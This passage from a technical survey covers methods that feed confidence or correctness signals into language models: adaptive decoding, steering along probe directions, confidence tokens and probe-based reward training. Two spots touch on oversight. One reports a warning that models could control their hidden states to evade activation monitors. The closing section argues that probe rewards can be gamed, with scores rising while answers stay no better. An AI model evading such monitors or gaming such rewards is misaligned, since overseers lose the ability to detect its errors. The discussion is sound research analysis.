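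CoCoA's printed formula doesn't resolve the disagreement. It gives the passage less weight as conflict rises, although the text describes the opposite. It also keeps τ between 0 and 1. In that range the method can only move from the context distribution towards memory, which can hardly explain why the share of answers that followed a contradicting passage rose from 47.8% to 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues list the exponent as this weight plus a constant, which would make CoCoA a form of contrast. Because the formula is so uncertain, the reported gains are weak evidence for the design.

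### A small network that sets the contrast

The adaptive methods so far read only output probabilities. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, use an auxiliary network that reads attention. For every attention head, they calculate how attention divides between the passage and the text written so far. A single-layer network reads these shares from all heads and layers and predicts whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. If it predicts no conflict, the model picks its most probable token as usual. Otherwise, contrast applies with strength

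α′ = α / (1 + ŝ)

where ŝ is the average share across heads. With α = 1, the strength stays between 0.5 and 1. The paper describes ŝ as faithfulness to the passage, so contrast should weaken when the model already relies on it. As printed, however, the share is the part of attention that goes to the model's own text, which would have the reverse effect.

Zhou and colleagues tested different predictors with Llama 2 7B on questions of which half had a conflicting passage. GPT-4o graded the answers.

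| When contrast applies | Predictor's accuracy | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 66.0% |
| Always | – | 78.6% |
| At random | 50% | 71.5% |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Hidden state, layer 16 | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| Attention, all layers | 84.7% | 81.1% |

Both hidden-state predictors did worse than applying contrast to every question. A predictor has to be quite accurate before routing helps, because each conflict it misses loses the benefit of contrast. The attention network read all 32 layers while the other predictors read one each, so the table doesn't show that attention is the better input in general.

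Routing helps more when contrast is harmful. CAD cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions without a conflict from 75.9% to 22.9%, while the routed system reached 77.1%. But the predictor transferred poorly. When it was trained on another dataset of conflicts, Llama 2 7B scored 76.9% on the questions in the table, lower than with both contrast on every question and ordinary CAD, which scored 77.5%. The paper nevertheless says that transfer beat existing methods.

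### Comparing two finished answers

Instead of changing every token, a system can let the model answer with and without retrieved passages and then choose one of the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, base this choice on the likelihoods that the frozen model gives to both answers. Let D be the direct answer and R the answer written with the passages. Each ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token, given whatever stands after the bar:

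prior margin = ℓ(R | question) − ℓ(D | question)

binding margin = [ℓ(R | question, passages) − ℓ(R | passages)] − [ℓ(D | question, passages) − ℓ(D | passages)]

M = prior margin + 0.5 · binding margin

The system returns R if M is above −1.5. The prior margin measures how plausible the retrieved answer is from memory, compared with the direct answer. The binding margin subtracts an answer's likelihood without the question, so that a name doesn't score higher merely because the passages mention it often.

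In the running example, the prior margin is log 0.2 − log 0.8 = −1.39, using natural logarithms. With a binding margin of zero, the system would just accept 1976. A negative threshold makes sense because the model chose D as its answer to the bare question, so the prior margin will usually be negative.

Word overlap with the reference answers (F1), averaged over two sets of multi-step questions, was:

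| Model | Direct | With passages | TrustMargin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 |

For the 8B model, always picking the better answer would have scored about 50, so TrustMargin achieved 41% of the possible improvement. It chose the direct answer only 60% of the time when that answer was better, compared with 76% for the retrieved answer.

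A margin can improve answers without identifying their source. On all six of their models, Abbas and colleagues found that TrustMargin's score was significantly worse at detecting answers from memory than a comparison of the model with and without passages at the disputed token.

*Accept or Repair* uses an even simpler signal: whether the answer appears in the passage. If a sampled answer does, the system keeps it. Otherwise it tries up to two answers with contrast, and rejects one that repeats the model's unaided answer when the passage favours something else. This broke only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages and scored highest in the comparison above, but processed 1.71 times as many tokens as sampling. The check suits short answers that a passage states outright, and an auxiliary network for such questions has to improve on this text search. However, the check can't distinguish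 a wrong name from a right one if both appear in the passage.

### Reweighting each candidate

FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, uses a classifier instead of a second distribution. It follows from Bayes' rule:

P(y | text, a) ∝ P(y | text) · P(a | text, y)

Here y is a candidate token and a is a property that the finished text should have, such as a formal style. The classifier estimates the last factor from the text so far and the candidate, so it trains on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the complete text has the property. *Beyond Tokens* uses "guided decoding" for methods that select tokens with such a guidance function.

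If a means "the answer is correct", the formula uses a confidence signal to reweight next-token probabilities. Suppose the passage wrongly leads the model to give one year a probability of 0.9 and another year 0.1, while a classifier gives the first year a 0.1 chance of being correct and the second 0.9. Both products are 0.09, so each year ends up with a probability of 0.5. The second year would become more likely only if the classifier rated its chance of being correct at more than nine times that of the first.

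When a classifier's scores multiply the next-token probabilities and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, only the ratio between the scores matters. Scores of 0.01 and 0.09 have the same effect as 0.1 and 0.9. A signal with one value per question, such as P(IK) or semantic entropy, therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every candidate by the same factor and the rescaling cancels that factor. Reweighting needs a signal that distinguishes right from wrong continuations of the same text.

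FUDGE's classifier is separate from the language model and reads text. A probe on hidden states would need more computation here, because the model must process each candidate before the probe can read its hidden state. Scoring 100 candidates would take 100 extra model computations for every token written.

### Choosing whole reasoning steps

Scoring complete reasoning steps avoids most of this cost. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a confidence predictor for this purpose:

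1. They collected correct steps from published solutions to mathematics and common-sense questions, and had GPT-4o write a wrong version of each.
2. They ran the steps through the frozen language model and trained one probe per attention head on the head's output at the last token. The best probes judged up to 85% of steps correctly.
3. They joined the outputs of the best heads, as many as one layer contains, and trained a linear predictor on them. For Llama 2 7B, it has 4,097 learned values, the same as a linear probe on one hidden state.

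During reasoning, the model proposes several next steps. The system keeps the one with the highest

score = λ · β + (1 − λ) · P̄

where β is the predictor's confidence and P̄ is the geometric mean of the step's token probabilities. This resembles the mixing formula, but it combines two scores for a finished step and leaves the next-token distribution unchanged. The average accuracies on five sets of questions were:

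| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 49.6% | 57.2% | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| Majority vote over several chains | 52.7% | 57.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Step search, model judges its own steps | 51.6% | 56.6% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Step search with the predictor | 53.3% | 58.7% | 71.5% | 77.6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same search and differ only in how they score steps. The predictor was better by 0.9 to 3.2 points. It beat majority voting, which needs no labels, by at most 1.5 points.

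Chen and colleagues also replaced the scoring with a random choice. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.6%, below the 53.7% of a single chain. But the random choice used neither the predictor nor the token probabilities, so this doesn't isolate the predictor's contribution. A predictor could also score well on the training data just by detecting a step's source, because GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps and the correct ones came from existing solutions. A predictor that had learned only this distinction would be of little use during reasoning, when the language model writes all the candidate steps.

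## Feeding a signal back into the model

Mixing and reweighting change the next-token distribution after the model has computed it. A signal can also be added earlier, as a special token, text in the prompt or a vector added to the hidden states, so that the model computes its output with the signal as an input. Adding a signal this way can change how confident the answer sounds without making the answer more likely to be right.

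### Control tokens

A control token is an extra item in the vocabulary that a model learns to associate with a style of reply. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, used such tokens to make a chatbot sound less certain when it was probably wrong. The chatbot, BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters and answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly. They built the system in four steps:

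1. They trained an auxiliary network, the calibrator, on 50,000 of the chatbot's answers. It transforms the hidden state of every token in the question and answer, keeps the highest value in each position of the resulting vectors, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.
2. They fine-tuned the chatbot with three control tokens, for admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and sounding confident. A text classifier supplied the labels for tone.
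3. They fine-tuned it again to take its own first answer as an extra input, so that it would change the tone and keep the content. With the confident token, 88% of the original chatbot's correct answers then stayed correct, compared with 57% before this step.
4. In use, the chatbot answers, the calibrator scores the answer, and the chatbot rewrites it. A score above 0.375 selects the confident token, and a lower one selects the doubt token. The threshold search left no range of scores for admitting ignorance.

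Human annotators then judged the tone and correctness of the replies:

| System | Replies that sound confident | Correct, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 28.0% | 13.7% |
| Calibrator chooses the token | 1.9% | 38.9% |
| Doubt token every time | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| Confident token every time | 96.5% | 7.9% |

The chatbot became more trustworthy mainly by sounding confident less often, in 72 of 3,793 replies, down from 1,062. But correct confident replies also fell, from about 145 to 28, so it now hedged most of its right answers. Overall accuracy was 5.1%, not significantly different from before. Using the confident token every time raised overall accuracy to 7.7%, so the token changed some answers as well as the tone.

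The calibrator may not have needed the hidden states. BERT, fine-tuned on the words alone, predicted correctness with an average cross-entropy of 0.1635, compared with 0.1650 for the calibrator. Giving every answer the same 4.8% chance of being correct would have scored about 0.19. Mielke and colleagues suggest that some kinds of question are hard for the chatbot, and that a text classifier can learn to recognize them.

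In a later method, the language model writes the confidence token itself. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, had a model answer training questions, added a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They blocked the gradients from the wrong answers themselves, so that the model learned to label its errors without learning to repeat them. The score is

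s = P(confident) / [P(confident) + P(unconfident)]

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. Because both probabilities come from the same softmax, the score also equals

s = σ((w₁ − w₂) · LN(h(L)))

where w₁ and w₂ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix W. A confidence token is therefore a linear probe on the normalised final hidden state, except that training has also changed the model that produces the state.

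This score determined which questions Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B passed to Llama 3 70B. On four sets of questions, the method beat token probabilities and two ways of asking the model for its confidence. It also did better at rejecting multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, a task it was not trained for. Because the token comes after the answer it describes, it can't improve that answer and can only affect what the model writes next or what the surrounding system does.

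### Labels computed from the model's own states

A signal can also go into the prompt as ordinary text, which leaves the weights unchanged. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, borrowed a design from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. Their version works as follows:

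1. Choose a direction in the hidden states of one layer.
2. Run the model on a sentence about moral or immoral behaviour, average the hidden states over the sentence's tokens, and measure how far the average lies along the direction.
3. Turn this number into a label of 0 or 1.
4. Put many sentences with their labels into the prompt, add a new sentence, and have the model predict its label.

The prompt doesn't describe the direction, so the model has to infer from the examples what the labels measure. One direction came from a logistic-regression probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, ranked from the first to the 512th.

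Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as the number of examples grew. It did best on the probe's direction, where performance rose quickly and then levelled off. It did better on the early principal components, which account for more of the variation, than on the late ones. In every case it performed well below an ideal observer with full access to the hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can report on only a small part of its hidden states.

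However, the result for the probe's direction has a simpler explanation. A morality probe's labels mostly agree with whether the sentence describes something immoral, so a model could predict them from the sentence's meaning without any access to its own states. Giving the same prompt to a different model would help separate the two explanations, because that model would have the sentences but not the first model's hidden states. The results for the later components are harder to explain this way because those components have no obvious meaning, but the model also reported them less well.

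The researchers also asked the model to write new sentences that would earn a given label. With 256 examples, Llama 3.1 8B could do this, most strongly for the probe's direction and more for early components than for late ones. The control was imprecise, since a prompt aimed at an early component usually moved the hidden states along it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. Writing about a theft, for example, also changes the hidden states because the words are different, so the model could pass this test without a separate ability to control them. Ji-An and colleagues warn that such control could let a model evade monitors that read its hidden states.

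An operator could insert a confidence probe's output into a prompt in the same way. These experiments give some reason to expect that a model could learn what such labels mean from examples, but a sentence's morality is much easier to recognise than an answer's correctness.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering changes the hidden states directly. If w is a probe's weight vector, the simplest version is

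h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. The probe's weighted sum then changes from w · h + b to w · h + b + α‖w‖. The probe's score therefore always rises when α is positive, whatever the rest of the model does with the change. A steering experiment has to measure something else, such as the confidence the model states, whether it declines to answer, or how many of its answers are right.

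The vector can come from a probe's weights, but many experiments instead subtract the average hidden state of one group of examples from that of another. The two methods can give quite different directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found that, on medical questions, the two directions classified errors about equally well, although their cosine similarity was only 0.23 to 0.54. Since several directions can be used to read the same signal, a probe's success doesn't show which one to steer along.

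### Changing the confidence a model expresses

The clearest evidence that steering can change a model's confidence without changing its answer comes from a test where the answer was already fixed. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose a confidence level. They then added vectors that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases.

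Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and at the colon just before the model states its confidence, in layers 30 to 35. It did not work at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer. The order of the layers suggests that the model assesses the answer soon after processing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when it has to state its confidence. In support of this, copying the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the high-confidence question and its answer stayed the same.

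Correctness could not change here because the answer was part of the prompt. The same push also raises or lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. It might correct a model that is too confident on average, but lowering confidence selectively would require a separate signal to set α for each answer.

Steering can also change whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B four possible answers and the option to abstain. They compared 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all answered correctly, and added the difference vector to the last token of the prompt in 500 new questions. The model abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. However, they chose the cases by the gap between the model's confidence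 in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may partly encode the decision to abstain, which makes the result weaker evidence about confidence.

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) avoids this problem by taking its directions from a different task. These directions tracked how uncertain the model's output scores were on factual multiple-choice questions, and also predicted its stated confidence and its decisions to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker effect, and only in some tests, so the model seems to have other ways of reaching the same decision.

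### Trying to change correctness

Steering towards correctness is likely to help less, partly because a fixed vector contains no information about the particular question. If the right answer is B for one question and D for the next, adding the same vector can't supply both. It can help only by causing behaviour that is useful across questions, such as more careful reasoning.

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, in *Unsure but Certain* (2026), tested this on diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps, beginning with the positions they predict most confidently. Swapping letters in the wording of school mathematics problems lowered LLaDA 8B's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982. A linear probe on the average hidden state of the answer's tokens ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an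 AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence.

They then pushed every answer token's hidden state along the probe's direction. They scaled the vector so that α = 1 added exactly 1 to the probe's weighted sum, which would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.73. The results for LLaDA were:

| Measurement | Change per unit of α |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the model's own answer | −0.0016 |
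| The same, when the answer was right | −0.0014 |
| The same, when the answer was wrong | −0.0017 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | +0.0002 (not significant) |
| Accuracy when the model answers again | +0.4 percentage points (not significant) |

Pushing towards "correct" slightly lowered the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not the answer was right. Random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. Yadav and colleagues call the direction a handle on confidence and not on correctness. This somewhat overstates its effect on confidence, since the probability of the model's answer changed by only about 1.3% across the whole range they tested, from −4 to 4. The accuracy test used 100 questions, and its slope amounts to about 3 points over the full range, so it can't rule out a small improvement.

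They had also tried a different probe during generation, one that detects typing errors in the question almost perfectly. They used its score to delay positions that the errors seemed to affect, but this didn't improve the ranking of answers. They explain that the score, like P(IK), describes the question and is nearly the same for every answer to it.

Liu ran a larger test with Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, focusing on errors the model should have been able to avoid, defined as those where at least 60% of ten sampled answers to the same question were right. A probe separated these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger class. Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

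A majority vote over ten samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model was capable of more correct answers. Liu's explanation is that the direction for these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task. Steering along the component shared by all error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and erasing the direction lowered it by 3.6. But the probe found only 34% of the errors it was meant to detect, so these results are weaker evidence of what steering could do with a strong signal. A separate correctness probe was still useful for deciding when to abstain, with an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, compared with at most 0.569 for the five output-side measures.

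### A case where accuracy rose

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), steering did raise accuracy. The paper's probes detect how a prompt describes the model, the task or the audience. For example, the probe for "self-assessed capability" separates prompts that call the model a mathematical expert from prompts that call it a small model that often makes mistakes. Steering Qwen3 14B along this probe's direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Steering a 30-billion-parameter model along a direction for effort shortened its output by 28% and raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

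These gains show that a direction associated with confidence can affect correctness, but they may be fragile. All four percentages match scores out of 16 (4, 7, 13 and 14 correct), so the tests may have been very small. An accuracy of 25% is also unusually low for a model of this kind on school mathematics, so the steering may have prevented answers from being cut off or badly formatted without improving the reasoning.

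The direction also differs from a correctness probe in that it was learned from instructions, so adding it probably works much like adding the instruction "you are an expert" to the prompt. It can switch the model to a different way of working, which is the kind of help a fixed vector can give.

Even among these directions, accurate probing didn't guarantee that steering would work. In the three larger Qwen models, probes identified with 83% to 100% accuracy whether the prompt asked for an explanation for a researcher or a young child, but steering along that direction barely changed the answers. Li and colleagues describe this information as present in the hidden states but unused by later layers.

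Steering the source of an answer has a similar limit. The conflict direction in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* could move most answers from the passage to memory, but this improves accuracy only when memory is right and the passage is wrong.

### Confidence regulation neurons

Language models also contain parts that adjust confidence without any outside signal. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of neuron (single units) in the last layer's feed-forward network.

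Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the output matrix W. Each one adds a vector v to the final hidden state in a direction that W almost ignores, so W · v is close to zero. The vector barely changes any token's score directly, but it makes the hidden state larger, and layer normalisation then divides by a larger number. Ignoring the learned scaling and offset in that step, the new scores are approximately

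W · LN(h + v) ≈ [spread(h) / spread(h + v)] · W · LN(h)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the numbers in a vector. If v doubles the spread, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The model is less confident, but its first choice is the same. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose hidden states have 768 numbers, about a dozen directions were nearly invisible to W in this way, and the entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into them.

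Token frequency neurons instead shift the next-token distribution towards or away from how often each token appears in text overall. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance.

Both kinds can limit the damage from confident mistakes. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. This neuron also had the largest effect on repeated text of six entropy neurons in that model. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and held the neuron's activity down to its earlier average during the repetition. This reduced the entropy of the next-token distribution by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less certain when it could easily copy the earlier text. Disabling three attention heads that detect such repetition made the neuron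 much less active, so it appears to respond to a signal from earlier in the network.

Researchers found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. These neurons show that a model's confidence can be adjusted while leaving its preferred token almost unchanged. However, they regulate confidence in the next token, not in the truth of a whole answer.

### Conditioning on an author vector

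The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed making a source signal part of the model from the start of training. Along with each text, the model would receive a vector for the text's author, and training would adjust this vector to help predict the author's words. All documents by one person would share a vector. When the author is unknown, the model would infer the vector from the text. A separate network would translate between vectors and names, and other vectors would represent dates and places.

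Reading the vector would give an estimate of who might have written a passage, and setting it would make the model write as a particular author. Demski suggests further training for one vector that represents a truthful and very knowledgeable author. The model would use this vector to answer factual questions but keep its ability to imitate other authors.

Nobody has tested the design, and it has some foreseeable problems. One person's scientific papers and social media posts can differ so much that a single vector describes neither well. Demski would let the date and other information account for such differences. The vector would also identify the kind of author who writes a certain way, not the document that supplied a fact. Two historians with very different vectors might still give the same year for Frank Thompson Jr.'s appointment.

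Setting the special vector to "knowledgeable" might give the model an expert's tone without an expert's accuracy, a problem also seen in steering experiments. Researchers could first test this by asking the model the same factual questions with different author vectors, and measuring separately how confident the answers sound and how many are right.

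## Training the model on the signal

A prompt or a steering vector has to supply the signal every time the model runs, whereas training can build it into the model's weights. One method uses a probe's score as a reward, so that the model learns to write text that scores well. Another trains the model to estimate its own chance of being right. The first method is riskier, because the model may learn to raise the score without improving its answers.

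### Features as Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Checking a biography takes a person or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to do millions of times. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes for most of this checking. They trained the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims.

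The training labels come from fact-checking long answers that the model wrote to about 21,000 questions from LongFact++, a dataset by Obeso and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost 5 million checkable claims from these answers and looked each one up on the web twice. It found support for 65% of the claims and classified 23% as false or unsupported. The rest were left undecided, in some cases because the two checks disagreed.

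The untrained model then tried to repair the false claims. It could maintain, correct or retract each one. It maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful, while 69% of the retractions were good. The model therefore dealt properly with only about one false claim in six, even though the prompt had flagged the claim as suspect.

Prasad and colleagues used the labels to train four probes on the frozen model's hidden states:

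- The localisation probe reads the answer token by token and marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a marked claim is false. Its AUROC was 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error, with an AUROC of 0.88.
- The retraction probe does the same for retractions, also with an AUROC of 0.88.

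Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and the first two probes flag doubtful claims.
2. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract each flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
3. The correction or retraction probe scores the continuation.
4. The original model judges whether the continuation is readable and on topic. The reward is the product of these judgements and the probe's score.
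5. Reinforcement learning updates the model.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers added a constraint that kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40. In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series titles, then interrupted itself and corrected the number to seven.

The two reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. Scoring the first 300 steps this way cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring them using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much.

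### What the 58% includes

On 999 new questions, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It includes the probes as well as the trained model, and picks the best of 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the outcome was roughly this:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The trained model didn't make the claim | 10 |
| Repairs earlier in the answer prevented it | 35 |
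| A repair corrected or retracted it (net) | 13 |
| It remained | 42 |

The trained model alone therefore hallucinates only 10% less. The largest share of the total reduction comes from leaving the repairs in the text, where the model reads them as it continues. Part of that effect needs no training. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, leaving the original model's repairs in the text prevented 24.9% of hallucinations. With the same probes, the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31% in total. Training accounts for most of the difference between 31% and 58%, since picking the best of 32 repairs added little.

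The third row is 13, lower than the 18 one might expect. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the system corrected 22% and retracted 36% of those it caught. Together, these repairs covered about a third of all the hallucinations, and a third of the 55 left after the first two rows is 18. The repairs probably added some errors of their own, partly because 15% of the flags were wrong.

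Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had done any damage:

- **Other abilities.** On ten standard benchmarks, nine scores changed by at most one point. The score on MMLU, a set of academic questions, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so Goodfire's phrase "no degradation" is slightly too strong.
- **Caution.** A model can avoid errors by saying less. Without repairs in the text, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original.
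- **Style.** In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.
- **Where the model changed.** Its next-token distributions had moved 10% to 20% further on unsupported claims than on supported ones, although this varied between training runs.

With repairs in the text, the number of claims fell by 4.5 to 59.1 per answer. The original model made about 15 unsupported claims per answer, so if most of the dropped claims would have been false, the drop could explain a large part of the 35 in the table. Making fewer claims is a reasonable way to reduce errors, but it doesn't mean the model got more facts right. In rare cases, repeated repairs also made the rest of the answer incoherent.

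The reward probes still worked after training. When they read the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's, the system corrected and retracted almost the same share of claims, though this comparison used a single training run. An operator can therefore run the trained model without keeping the original in memory. Probe scores were also better for choosing repairs than the ratings out of ten that the model wrote for its own repairs. With 256 candidate repairs from the original model, choosing by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

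### Updating the model and its detectors in turn

The probes in *Features as Rewards* stayed fixed while the language model changed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HADEMIF*, update both. Their framework has two auxiliary networks. A small decision tree reads output-side measurements, such as entropy, the gap between the most probable tokens and the agreement between three sampled responses. It outputs a number s between 0 and 1. An MLP reads hidden states and outputs a value m(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. Together they change each token's score u(v) before softmax:

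u′(v) = u(v) − s · log m(v)

This divides a token's unnormalised probability by m(v) raised to the power s. Suppose the only candidates are 1975, with a score of 2, and 1976, with a score of 1, so that 1976 has a probability of 0.27. If the MLP gives them m(v) values of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tree outputs s = 0.5, the probability of 1976 rises to 0.52. If s were 0, it would stay at 0.27.

The two networks first train alone for 40 passes through the data. For another five passes, each batch of examples then updates the language model through LoRA adapters while the networks stay fixed, and afterwards updates the networks while the language model stays fixed. Both updates minimise the same loss, which is lower when the adjusted probabilities favour the reference answer. The averages for Llama 2 7B on five sets of short-answer questions were:

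| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.118 | 45.1% |
| Agreement between samples | 0.125 | 51.3% |
| Calibration-Tuning (best other fine-tuning method) | 0.075 | 47.6% |
| Two networks, frozen model | 0.070 | 52.0% |
| Two networks, alternating updates | 0.058 | 54.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the networks alone. Alternating updates added a smaller gain, at the price of changing the language model.

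Zhou and colleagues call the tree's output the probability of a hallucination, but the loss contains no hallucination labels. The tree learns whatever strength of adjustment makes reference answers more probable, so its output isn't necessarily a good confidence signal. One advantage of the shared loss is that it doesn't reward the language model for misleading the networks, because all three are trained to predict the same reference answers.

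### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

Training a model to predict whether it will be right uses correctness as the target, so a probe's mistakes can't become part of the goal. What the model learns may still be narrower than the target suggests. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They compared it with

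consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the M options. A model that gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. If its favourite is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

Each model got LoRA adapters and a linear probe on its last layer. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics didn't appear in training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. The trained probes reached 0.73, though part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence. The adapted models could no longer answer questions, so an operator would need the original model for answers and the adapted copy for confidence estimates.

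On medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The reversal probably occurred because the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions. After training on arithmetic, models gave estimates that followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions, the closer the estimate came to consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns how well it does on familiar topics, and on other topics relies on how concentrated its answers are.

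Consistency was the more general signal. The models learned it earlier in training, and a probe in the middle of the network still tracked it after accuracy tracking had mostly disappeared. But consistency can't reveal a model's confident errors. In a multiple-choice test, an operator can calculate it from the option probabilities without training anything.

Other fine-tuning has transferred further. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training on English trivia questions improved the model's self-assessment on other datasets, in other languages, and on invented facts it had recently learned, which it couldn't have recognised as familiar trivia. These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues, because a model that had learned to read its own consistency could improve on all three tests.

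Training can also transfer from decisions to reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in a game in which it either answered a question or delegated it. Although the only labels were "answer" and "delegate", the confidence the model later stated in a separate task matched its uncertainty more closely. A linear probe could also read that uncertainty more easily from the hidden states in which the model reported its confidence. As in the steering experiments, interventions along the relevant directions changed the reports but left accuracy mostly intact. The study measured uncertainty between answer options, so the closer match doesn't show that the model recognised when it was confident but wrong.

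### Better scores without better answers

The main objection to using a probe's score as a reward is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument has four premises:

1. A probe's score is only a proxy. It agrees with correctness on examples like those it was trained on, and may not do so elsewhere.
2. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the answers improve.
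3. Some ways of raising the score without improving the answers are easier to learn than giving better answers.
4. An operator who checks the trained model with the same probe won't notice.

If all four claims hold, the score keeps rising while the answers stay the same or get worse, and the operator loses a tool for detecting errors. Cases such as Sadasivan's cooking probe, which failed on new prompts, make it hard to dispute that the score is a proxy. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, because that is how reinforcement learning works. People mostly disagree about what is easiest to learn, which can differ from case to case.

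*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a small robotics experiment. The experimenters chose between candidate actions using features in the robot controller's hidden states that were associated with success. The chosen actions scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified controller succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, and the experiment selected actions without training the controller, but it shows that a score can rise without any improvement in performance.

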